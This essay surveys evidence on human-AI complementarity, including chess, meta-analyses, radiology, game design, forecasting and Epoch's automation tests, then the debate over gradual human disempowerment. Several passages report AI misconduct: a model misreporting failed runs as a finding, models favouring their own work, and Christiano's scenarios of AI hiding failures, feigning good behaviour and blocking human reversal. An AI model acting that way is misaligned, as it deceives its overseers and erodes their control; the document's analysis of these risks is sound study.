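Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion in 1985, first used computers to look things up. According to The New Atlantis, he prepared to play eight German players at once by studying their earlier games in a database, and won 7–1. Programs that played chess helped him much less. By the early 1990s they were dangerous opponents, but he found their play ugly and not very useful for training.

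A few years later, people and chess programs were playing as partners, in teams that chess players called centaurs. Some of the world's top players competed with computer help in León, Spain, from 1998 to 2002. Eight larger "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let people use computers however they liked.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from 2013, compares 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers that played without people in the same years. It judges the moves with a newer program, Stockfish 4. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, compared with about 50 expected by chance. But their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Against a larger group that included programs up to five years newer, the teams still agreed more often with Stockfish and nearly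 matched the computers on the average size of mistakes.

This is decent evidence that people were adding something, since they were working with the weaker programs of 2005–2008. However, a team might agree with Stockfish just because it consulted several programs, even if no person saw anything the programs missed.

Engines have since become so strong that people no longer add anything measurable, but it is hard to say when that happened. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, written after the AlphaZero program had beaten a leading engine, still called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet and said AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against it. That was an opinion, not a match result, but it suggests that some serious players in the late 2010s still thought people helped. Strong engines also draw most of their games with each other, so a small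 human contribution could have disappeared without changing many results.

If the change came during the 2010s, people were useful partners for somewhere between ten and twenty years.

### When is the pair better than both?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general answer by combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the review expresses them in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within an experiment.

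On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. If only performance mattered, it would usually have been better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever did better.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than AI, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone, but where AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

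One of these experiments shows the difference with two tasks that had the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews went from 55% alone to 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgment mattered because in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

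The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. However, the review had only 34 results for creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

How well people perform compared with AI matters most for whether they are replaced, because this changes as AI improves. If the AI in the bird experiment had been right 95% of the time, the same people might well have made its answers less accurate.

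### Why a good partner can become a bad one

In an invented example, a claims handler and an AI system each estimate the cost of repairing a house. The handler is typically off by $1,000, and the handler's errors are unrelated to the AI's. The insurer can take a simple average of the two estimates or weight them to minimize the combined error.

| AI's typical error | Error of a simple average | Error with the best weights | Best weight for the handler |
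|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $707 | $707 | 50% |
| $500 | $559 | $447 | 20% |
| $100 | $502 | $99.50 | 1% |

When the AI and the handler are equally accurate, averaging their estimates removes almost 30% of the error, because their mistakes partly cancel out. Once the AI is twice as accurate, a simple average is worse than the AI's estimate alone, but the handler can still help if the insurer gives the handler's estimate less weight. In the last row, the handler helps by only 50 cents, which would hardly justify a salary.

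The handler's estimate should get less weight if the handler and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the AI's typical error is $500 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight for the handler's estimate is zero, even though the handler knows just as much as before.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a more realistic case in which people misjudge how much the AI's information overlaps with their own. A person and an AI together can then outperform each of them alone only if the AI's ability lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, people lose more by misusing the AI's advice than they gain from it. Above the upper threshold, the AI does better without the person. As the overlap increases, the thresholds move closer together, until the pair can't outperform both members at any level of AI ability. When there is little overlap,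 the lower threshold disappears, and people benefit even from a weak AI.

Real experts can make this kind of mistake. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance.

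### What changed with generative AI?

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older programs that sorted or predicted things. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. This time AI agents did most of the work, searching for papers, reading them and extracting 1,955 results from 420 of them.

The pattern was much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20.

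Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested AI alone. The other results, more than 90% of the total, can show that AI helped people, but not whether a team of people and AI did better than AI alone. An employer deciding whether to fill a vacancy needs that comparison.

Both kinds of benefit were larger when people and AI divided the work, for example by doing different subtasks. This fits a suggestion from the 2024 review that people do badly when they have to second-guess a complete answer from a machine that is better than they are. But experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways that could explain the larger benefits. The analysis also tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests.

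The new estimates have other weaknesses. The humans checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. Because the studies had to be peer-reviewed, many probably tested models that were already out of date.

Experiments may also underestimate people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that people need experience and feedback to make good decisions, and raises the possibility that the poor results of 2024 partly reflect how researchers study collaboration. Someone who spends half an hour with an unfamiliar system has little chance to learn when it tends to be wrong. A claims handler who sees which claims end up in court might learn this over several years, unless the insurer replaces the system every few months.

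### Combining answers without a conversation

A person and an AI can work together usefully without talking to each other, by answering separately and having a formula combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this approach on more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because people and machines made different kinds of mistakes. Adding a person to a group of AI systems improved accuracy, and so did adding an AI system to a group of people.

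The benefit was much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which covers realistic AI oversight tasks in several fields. Simply combining the judgments of people and AI added 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of AI alone. People were right and AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who always knew which to believe could have added at most 8.9 points.

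Those 8.9 points are still worth having, especially if some of them come from correcting dangerous mistakes, but the simple combination captured less than a twentieth of them. The AI needed the people's help on about one question in eleven, and nobody could reliably tell which questions those were.

### One person where there used to be two

AI can also take a colleague's place, so the organization keeps people in the role but needs fewer of them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested something like this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2025). Employees developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it.

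For that task, one person with AI could do the work of two. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce outstanding ideas, which is a reason to keep both people. But a manager who needs only adequate ideas might decide not to replace the next person who leaves. The experiment didn't track whether the company later employed fewer people.

A breast cancer screening trial in Sweden provides stronger evidence because it involved about 106,000 real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI assessed the risk first, and most of the low-risk scans went to one radiologist instead of two. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 that radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be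 due to chance.

Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in reading work. If 100 women used to need 200 readings, they would now need about 112. A hospital could use the saved time to screen more women or shorten waiting lists, so the number of radiologists need not fall by 44%. A hospital that already struggled to recruit might stop trying to hire a second reader.

The trial shows that AI can replace one of two radiologists without missing more cancers, but it didn't test AI reading scans alone, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist adds. On most scans, that radiologist also no longer has a colleague who might disagree.

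### A market for computer games

Many people expect human taste to stay useful longer than human skill. Even if AI writes the code, people may still know better what other people enjoy, or customers may pay extra for something a person made, even if it is no better. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested both ideas in an artificial market with 1,025 participants across three preregistered studies.

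In the first study, 296 people each designed three computer games. They started with a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball. Over three rounds, they told an AI coding agent what to change and tried the new version. A second AI model designed games from the same starting points, but it sent the same coding agent only one message and could not try the game or improve it afterwards.

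Both kinds of game therefore relied on AI for the programming. The difference was whether a person or an AI decided what the game should be like.

The same participants then became customers. They tried a new game and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. A computer drew a random price, and they bought the game if the price was below their limit. Because their answers didn't affect the price, they had no reason to understate what the game was worth to them. The designers received whatever their customers said they would pay.

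On average, customers would pay 47 cents for a game that AI designed alone and 37 cents for one that a person designed. Of the 180 professionals in the second study, 51 worked in video games and the rest were graphic designers or content creators. In the third study, 549 new customers valued a mix of games from all three sources. They too would pay more for the AI's games than for the professionals', by 0.16 standard deviations.

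| Who designed the game | Average length of instructions | Overall rating compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 235 words | (baseline) |
| Professionals with the coding agent | 89 words | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Amateurs with the coding agent | 60 words | 0.34 standard deviations lower |

The customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI may have won by coming up with more ideas. The length of its instructions seems to support this. There was no sign at the top of the price range of brilliant games by people that one model could not match, though hundreds of different people might have produced a few.

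### What the designers and customers believed

The designers did not expect this result. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own game would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. They had a reason to be honest, because they could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. They changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before anyone had turned it into a game.

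Watching the AI work also helped the designers improve. Their later games were more fun, creative and polished, though still worth less to customers than the AI's. But the designers were, if anything, slightly less proud of these better games. People liked this job, and more than 80% of the amateurs' games had left their designers at least moderately proud.

To test whether customers would pay extra for human work, the researchers told some of them who had designed each game. This made almost no difference. Across the studies, customers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer didn't make them pay extra for human work either.

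Customers who were shown labels had noticed them, since they remembered them correctly for 93% of games. Customers who saw no labels could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones. They put the chance that a game was human-designed at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones.

A small preference for human work could still exist. In the first study, the AI's advantage was 11.8 cents without labels and 7.5 cents with them. That difference of about 4 cents could easily be due to chance, but a preference for human work would also shrink the AI's advantage. Even if the preference is real, it was too small to make up for the AI's better games.

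The market was also much smaller than a real one. Customers spent pennies on a minute of play, and the designers worked for minutes rather than weeks. A professional studio would have tested its games on players and thrown away the bad ones. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary creative jobs, but are less sure about bestselling books and music, where customers may care who the artist is. The customers also never met the designers, and someone who will not pay extra for a stranger's game may still pay much more for a human nurse. The result weakens the hope that customers will keep people employed, but does not rule it out for personal services.

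### Forecasting: from a clear lead to a tie

People still have an edge in some tests, but it can disappear quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
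|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots were doing worse in mid-2025 than a year earlier, but a forecast that extended that trend would have been badly wrong. The gap between the bots and the professionals in the latest season is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a different test.

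Individual people still did well. The four best forecasters in summer 2026 were all human, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

These contests measure people against bots, so they can't show whether a mixed team would beat both. Combining people and bots that are equally good, as in the first row of the repair-cost example, helps most if they make different mistakes. But Wilson also found that adding members can hurt a team. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

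### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

People have a clearer advantage in jobs that require many kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The two best models met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

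A score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier standards, and their work on every task would have been sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one case, a model ran an experiment with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing, and it took someone who understood the experiment to notice the mistake.

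A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. But the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, it closed about half of the remaining gap in one model generation.

Epoch had already dropped one task from the test. A model could now usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step in its own daily work. Nobody had to leave, and the change is a very small example of within-collective substitution.

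The models also tended to favor their own output over better work by people. If an organization let such a model choose between its own draft and an employee's, people could lose the work before the model was better at it.

### Is complementarity a stage?

For a single, unchanging task, complementarity between people and AI looks temporary. Chess programs were at first too weak to help, then became useful partners, and eventually played just as well without human help. Basic charts at Epoch seem to be near the end of the same sequence, and forecasting may be somewhere in the middle.

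How long the stage lasts depends a lot on whether the person knows things the AI doesn't. A chess program can see the whole board, so its partner has no private information. A claims handler who has visited a flooded house knows things that are not in the file and can therefore help even a much more accurate AI, at least until a camera drone can collect the same information. Dividing the work sensibly can also prolong the stage, because people then do the parts they are better at instead of checking answers they can't improve.

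The help also has to be worth its cost. A company wouldn't employ a handler just to reduce an error from $100 to $99.50. But a tiny improvement may be worth more than a salary in work where one mistake can ruin everything, as in the O-ring model.

An organization could need people for much longer than any one of its tasks does. For example, Epoch's employees who no longer make basic charts can design difficult ones. But to keep people needed, new tasks would have to appear at least as fast as AI learns the old ones, and the forecasting bots went from their worst result against professional forecasters to a tie in only about a year.

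Nearly all these experiments also score people against an answer that is already settled, such as the species of a bird or whether a woman has cancer. This limits what they can show about influence, because a question such as whether an insurer should be more generous to flood victims has no settled answer. Overruling the AI on that question is not in itself an error. Even where there is a right answer, an organization might reasonably accept a few more mistakes so that a person can still say no. In the hotel review experiment, accuracy was four percentage points lower when people made the decision than when AI was used alone.

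The game market shows that people can lose one role and keep their influence through another. The designers lost to the AI, but customers still decided what each game was worth, and the AI succeeded only by making games they liked. That would no longer be true if AI agents also did the buying and chose by some standard of their own.

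## The argument that gradual replacement ends in disempowerment, and the replies, 2019–2026

People who lose their jobs to AI may still have influence as customers, owners and voters. Some AI researchers argue that competition could erode this influence too, without any AI system seizing power or anyone choosing the result.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, published an early version of this argument in March 2019. His *What failure looks like* describes a slow failure and a fast one. In the slow one, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI gets very good at goals that people can easily measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, so an automated police force might learn to suppress complaints and hide its failures. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change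 the world, while their advisers merely convinced them that they were succeeding. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

In the fast failure, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well only until they no longer need to. This would probably end in sudden breakdown, but Christiano also described a quieter ending. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate, a leader might keep formal authority but lose all influence, giving orders that have no effect.

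Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people who delegate their work to, say, 100 billion AI "employees" might be unable to reverse that decision. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying.

Christiano's stories assume that developers fail to make AI do what people intend. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four coauthors dropped that assumption and argued that people could lose their influence over society even if each AI system did what its operator asked. They credit several earlier writers with parts of the idea. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, for example, had described companies that automate themselves and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because the deals go faster. Once such companies can supply each other with everything they need, they have no commercial reason to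 look after people.

### The six claims

In slightly simplified form, Kulveit and colleagues make these claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
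3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of control.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich industry uses its money to change the law.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. In the extreme case they can't even feed themselves.

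The most original claim is that people exert control without trying. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep enough of them reasonably satisfied. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn because companies need their work.

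Every modern society so far has needed human work, so the evidence for this claim is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to the public. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a government's need for taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive. Norway was already a democracy by then, though, and every oil state still needs people to staff its army.

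If the six claims hold, people could be disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In the relative version, the economy grows fast and people live well on investments or a basic income, while workers' share of national income falls towards zero. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations that nobody wants or understands. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People might then have unlimited cheap entertainment made by AI but be unable to afford a home or enough food.

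### Four reasons to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why companies would keep handing over work even if nobody wanted the final result.

*Competitive pressure* is the simplest mechanism. Once AI makes good enough decisions, an insurer that requires people to approve every one will be slower and more expensive than an insurer that doesn't.

AI also has an advantage in *scalability*. It takes years to train a good claims handler, but the insurer can copy a good AI agent for the price of the computing power and run the copies day and night.

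*Governance gaps* make people more expensive than they need to be. An employer has to pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI agents. Legislators could close these gaps more easily than the others, because they created much of the problem.

*Anticipatory disinvestment* means that people and companies stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. Suppose training as a loss adjuster would cost a young woman $30,000 and raise her pay by $5,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, she would earn an extra $150,000. If she expects AI to take over the job after five years, she would earn only an extra $25,000, less than the training costs, so she doesn't train.

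Someone who decides against becoming a loss adjuster because she expects AI to do the job may be wrong about AI. But if enough people make the same choice, insurers will run short of loss adjusters and have to buy AI anyway. An insurer can then lack the people it would need to reverse the change, even before AI can do their work, whereas attrition at least starts with a department full of experienced people.

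### The argument for one organization

The argument is easier to check in one organization, such as the insurer with 40 claims handlers. Some of the argument's steps are premises that could be false, while others follow from earlier steps under fairly ordinary conditions.

| Step | Premise or consequence? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes the cheaper member of the team | Premise | Expensive mistakes, fines, or customers who insist on people |
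| People leave their roles | Follows if managers choose by cost | Job guarantees and laws |
| The people who remain can't check the work | Premise | Enough trained staff, or AI that explains its work truthfully |
| Rivals with fewer people grow | Follows if customers and investors mainly want low costs | Rules that apply to every rival |
| The same happens at the regulator, the courts and the ombudsman | Premise | Public bodies that keep people even though AI is cheaper |

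A few people with good tools and enough time might supervise a department well even after AI has replaced most of its staff, so the argument needs a separate reason to think people won't be able to check the AI's work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will work too fast, at too large a scale and in ways too complex for people to oversee. This is plausible if managers use AI to save time, since every hour spent checking reduces the time saved.

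People can also lose influence even when they understand the work. A profile of gradual disempowerment by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, imagines a company whose board overrules its AI's advice. The share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The board can still overrule the AI, but investors punish it for doing so.

The premise about public bodies is probably the weakest. An ombudsman's office can keep its human staff without losing customers to a cheaper competitor. Kulveit and colleagues give other reasons for governments to adopt AI, such as lower costs, tighter control over officials and competition with other countries, but the last of these puts much more pressure on an army than on an ombudsman. Even an office that keeps its staff, though, loses much of its influence if it can't understand the companies it investigates.

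The argument also assumes that the AI follows something other than the wishes of the people concerned, such as a measure of profit. If the AI became more generous to flood victims whenever the insurer's human members wanted that, those members would still have influence, even if none of them handled claims. Most of the later dispute is about whether AI would follow people's wishes in this way.

### How a cost gap compounds

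Much of this argument rests on competition between organizations, where even a small difference in costs can matter if it lasts. In an invented example, two insurers each have half the market and charge $100 for a policy. One relies on people and spends $95 per policy, while the other relies more on AI and spends less. Each reinvests everything it earns to serve more customers the next year, and both can find enough customers to do so.

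If the rival spends $90, it can turn each policy into 100/90 policies the next year, so it grows by 11.1%. The insurer that relies on people grows by 5.3%. The ratio of the rival's size to the other insurer's therefore rises by about 5.6% each year (95/90). The table shows the remaining market share of the insurer that relies on people.

| Rival's cost per policy | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
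|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 43% | 37% | 25% |
| $76 | 25% | 10% | 1% |

At $100 a policy, the insurer that relies on people grows to almost three times its original size in 20 years, even as it loses market share. This is relative disempowerment at the level of an organization. If competition pushed the price down to $92, that insurer would lose money on every policy and shrink by about 3% a year, while its rival, with costs of $90 a policy, would still grow. The market shares in the table would be the same at either price, because the price cancels out of the ratio between the two insurers' sizes.

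Real markets are messier than this. Some customers stay with the company they know, and a rival with good prospects can borrow money and grow much faster. Most importantly, the insurer that relies on people would probably notice the problem in the first few years and start using AI itself. Both companies could then replace their people in order to compete, without either one closing.

In this example, if payroll taxes account for the whole $5 gap between $95 and $90, a government could stop the process by taxing AI work equally. A measure that raised the rival's cost to only $91 would slow the process, leaving the other insurer with 39% of the market after ten years instead of 37%. Kulveit and colleagues note that the more value is lost to a restriction, the more companies gain by getting around it. A country that restricts AI when others don't may also lose ground to them.

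### Is it a separate risk?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, spent a couple of days on the paper and published rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He concluded that the most convincing versions of the paper's argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He could imagine all humans losing power even if developers had solved alignment, but guessed this was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

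Davidson's main argument is that somebody has to receive the income. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition might well force an owner to let AI run a business unsupervised, but not to give the AI the profits.

He also couldn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, so they could make agreements, and if alignment worked, they could ask a truthful AI where things were heading.

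Kulveit replied in the comments that this misunderstands institutions. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it rather than directing it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, has predecessors dating back to about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution in the same way.

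He posed a dilemma about government AI. If it serves the state in general, officials will just approve whatever it does. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

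Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. Monarchy therefore shows that formal authority can outlast influence, but it is a poor example of people losing influence without noticing. American shareholders fit the argument better because they lost control to hired managers without violence, though they later regained some control.

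### Might it be good to hand over decisions?

Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues wrongly treat every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an aligned AI might run things better and even give people more effective control over what happens. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a serious mistake.

If "aligned" means that the AI follows what people want, even when they change their minds, it is hard to dispute that people would keep their influence with aligned AI. But people can want different things, as an insurer's shareholders, managers and customers do, for example. Kulveit used a weaker meaning, in which an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts in a way that isn't terrible. He thinks people could still lose their influence with that kind of AI, and Davidson disagrees.

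One of the paper's coauthors gave a different answer in the same discussion. Developers might know how to build an aligned AI, but it might be slower or more expensive. Companies that used it could then fall behind competitors, like the insurer that relied on people, and misaligned AI would spread even though the technical problem had a solution. Davidson replied to another version of this argument that it is really about misaligned AI, so the two sides may disagree partly about what to call the problem.

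Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several competing groups of countries, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them. In his scenario, people have to compete by using AI systems that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99% of the resources on something else. Many people adopt beliefs that justify this and treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because it requires large changes in culture.

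### Can people fix the problems as they appear?

Davidson doesn't think people need to do much about gradual disempowerment yet. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes visible, it may be too late to respond, but a gradual problem leaves time to study it, and people could use better AI to help solve it. If everybody were losing power, they would all have a strong reason to act.

He adds that moderate misalignment may not last, because developers could assign millions of AI systems to research the problem. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI.

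Christiano had already given several reasons why a gradual failure might be hard to fix. People would correct the early problems by improving the measures that AI pursues, but this work would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI too. The public might demand reform, but he expected those demands to be badly directed. A country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

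A remedy for one kind of disempowerment can also worsen another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this would better protect people from the market but leave them more exposed to the state.

The coauthor who replied to Davidson doubted that leaders would cooperate even if they understood the danger. Some might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left their AI unconstrained afterwards. Those who refused might lose to those who accepted. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

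Davidson is right that time helps, but only if people can see what they are losing. Nobody measures people's influence, although governments count jobs and incomes every month. On the committee of nine, people lost most of their influence while they were still a majority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A high share wouldn't prove that people had lost influence, since the AI might be doing what they wanted, but regulators would at least know where to look if the share rose rapidly.

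### Will property keep people secure?

Many people expect humans to stay in charge because humans own the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a simple version of this argument, in which AI takes over all labour and everybody has equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone then earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays about the same.

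The assumption that large and small fortunes earn equal returns may be unrealistic. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts the economist Thomas Piketty's evidence that larger fortunes earn higher returns because their owners can hire better managers and find more opportunities. The largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010. If this pattern continued, ownership would become more and more concentrated. That would greatly reduce most people's influence, though the owners would still be human.

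Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humanity as a whole could lose its share. His example is Europe's landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and political power at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years.

Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and much of the gain went to new businesses that landowners had no stake in. Millidge thinks modern investors would have the same problem because index funds mostly hold established companies. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

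Millidge also argues that owners can't capture everything new businesses produce, because they don't know in advance what those businesses are worth. If newcomers get a constant share of the value in each round of growth, even 1%, the original owners' share keeps shrinking, and over many rounds the loss becomes large.

But the size of the loss matters a great deal. Suppose the economy doubles in each round, and the original owners reinvest everything but lose 1% of the gains on their capital to newcomers. Their wealth grows by a factor of 1.99 each round, so their share of the economy would take about 138 rounds to halve. If they lost 50% of the gains, their share would fall below 6% after ten rounds. Millidge thinks established owners have historically captured less than half the value, which would make the second case closer to the truth.

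Britain's newcomers, the industrialists, were people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing to them. Humans would lose control of capital only if AI systems owned property or ran companies that no person effectively controlled. Current law doesn't let AI systems own anything, and Millidge himself sees little economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents. He wants governments to prevent it, and thinks people might live very well even as their share fell.

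Readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, also disputed the history in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One commented that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles in the 18th century, about 2% of its population, and far fewer people live off inherited land now. A third argued that aligned AI would change the comparison completely, because aristocrats would probably have kept their position if a share of industrialists and workers equal to their share of the capital had been fully devoted to making them richer.

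The dispute is therefore about alignment again, but also about the state, because property rights protect people only as long as somebody enforces them. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf compared a worker, who can earn more if she loses all her savings, with a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension. If nobody could earn wages, everybody would be in the pensioner's position. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that the powerful would have less reason to care what happened to everyone else.

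David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and another coauthor of the paper, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours what dependence on the state might look like. If people had no income besides a basic income, he said, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many would become something like full-time activists. Others might start to see "legacy humans" as a waste of resources that could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

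Davidson proposed reducing this dependence by having the government tax AI companies, give everybody a sum of capital, and require them to invest it and spend only the income. People would then own capital instead of relying on a monthly payment. A legislature could still repeal the scheme, but it would have to take property that people already owned, which is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

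None of this would guarantee influence, even for owners. Millidge expects investors to lose practical control of AI-run companies well before they lose their shares, much as stockholders did in the 1930s.

### Resistance and conflict

These debates mostly concern owners, leaders and machines. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they leave out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. In his view, they omit counteracting feedback, such as protests, strikes and new laws, and so describe a society that slides into catastrophe almost without opposition.

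Jedlička finds this hard to believe because earlier technologies provoked resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. The people whose jobs are at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

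He expects society to split between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced. Countries would respond differently. The European Union might cushion job losses, and China's government could control how fast AI spreads. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development. If enough people then believed a prediction of disempowerment and acted on it, they could keep it from coming true. The idea of gradual disempowerment has reached a wider audience. In October 2026 CBS News published an article about it under a headline saying it might be the hardest AI disaster to stop.

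The criticism is partly unfair. Christiano expected popular movements and countries that tried to slow down, and gave reasons why they would fail. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, and suggest that governments could use AI surveillance to stop unrest before it became effective. But they say little about how a conflict would unfold, and Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't obvious.

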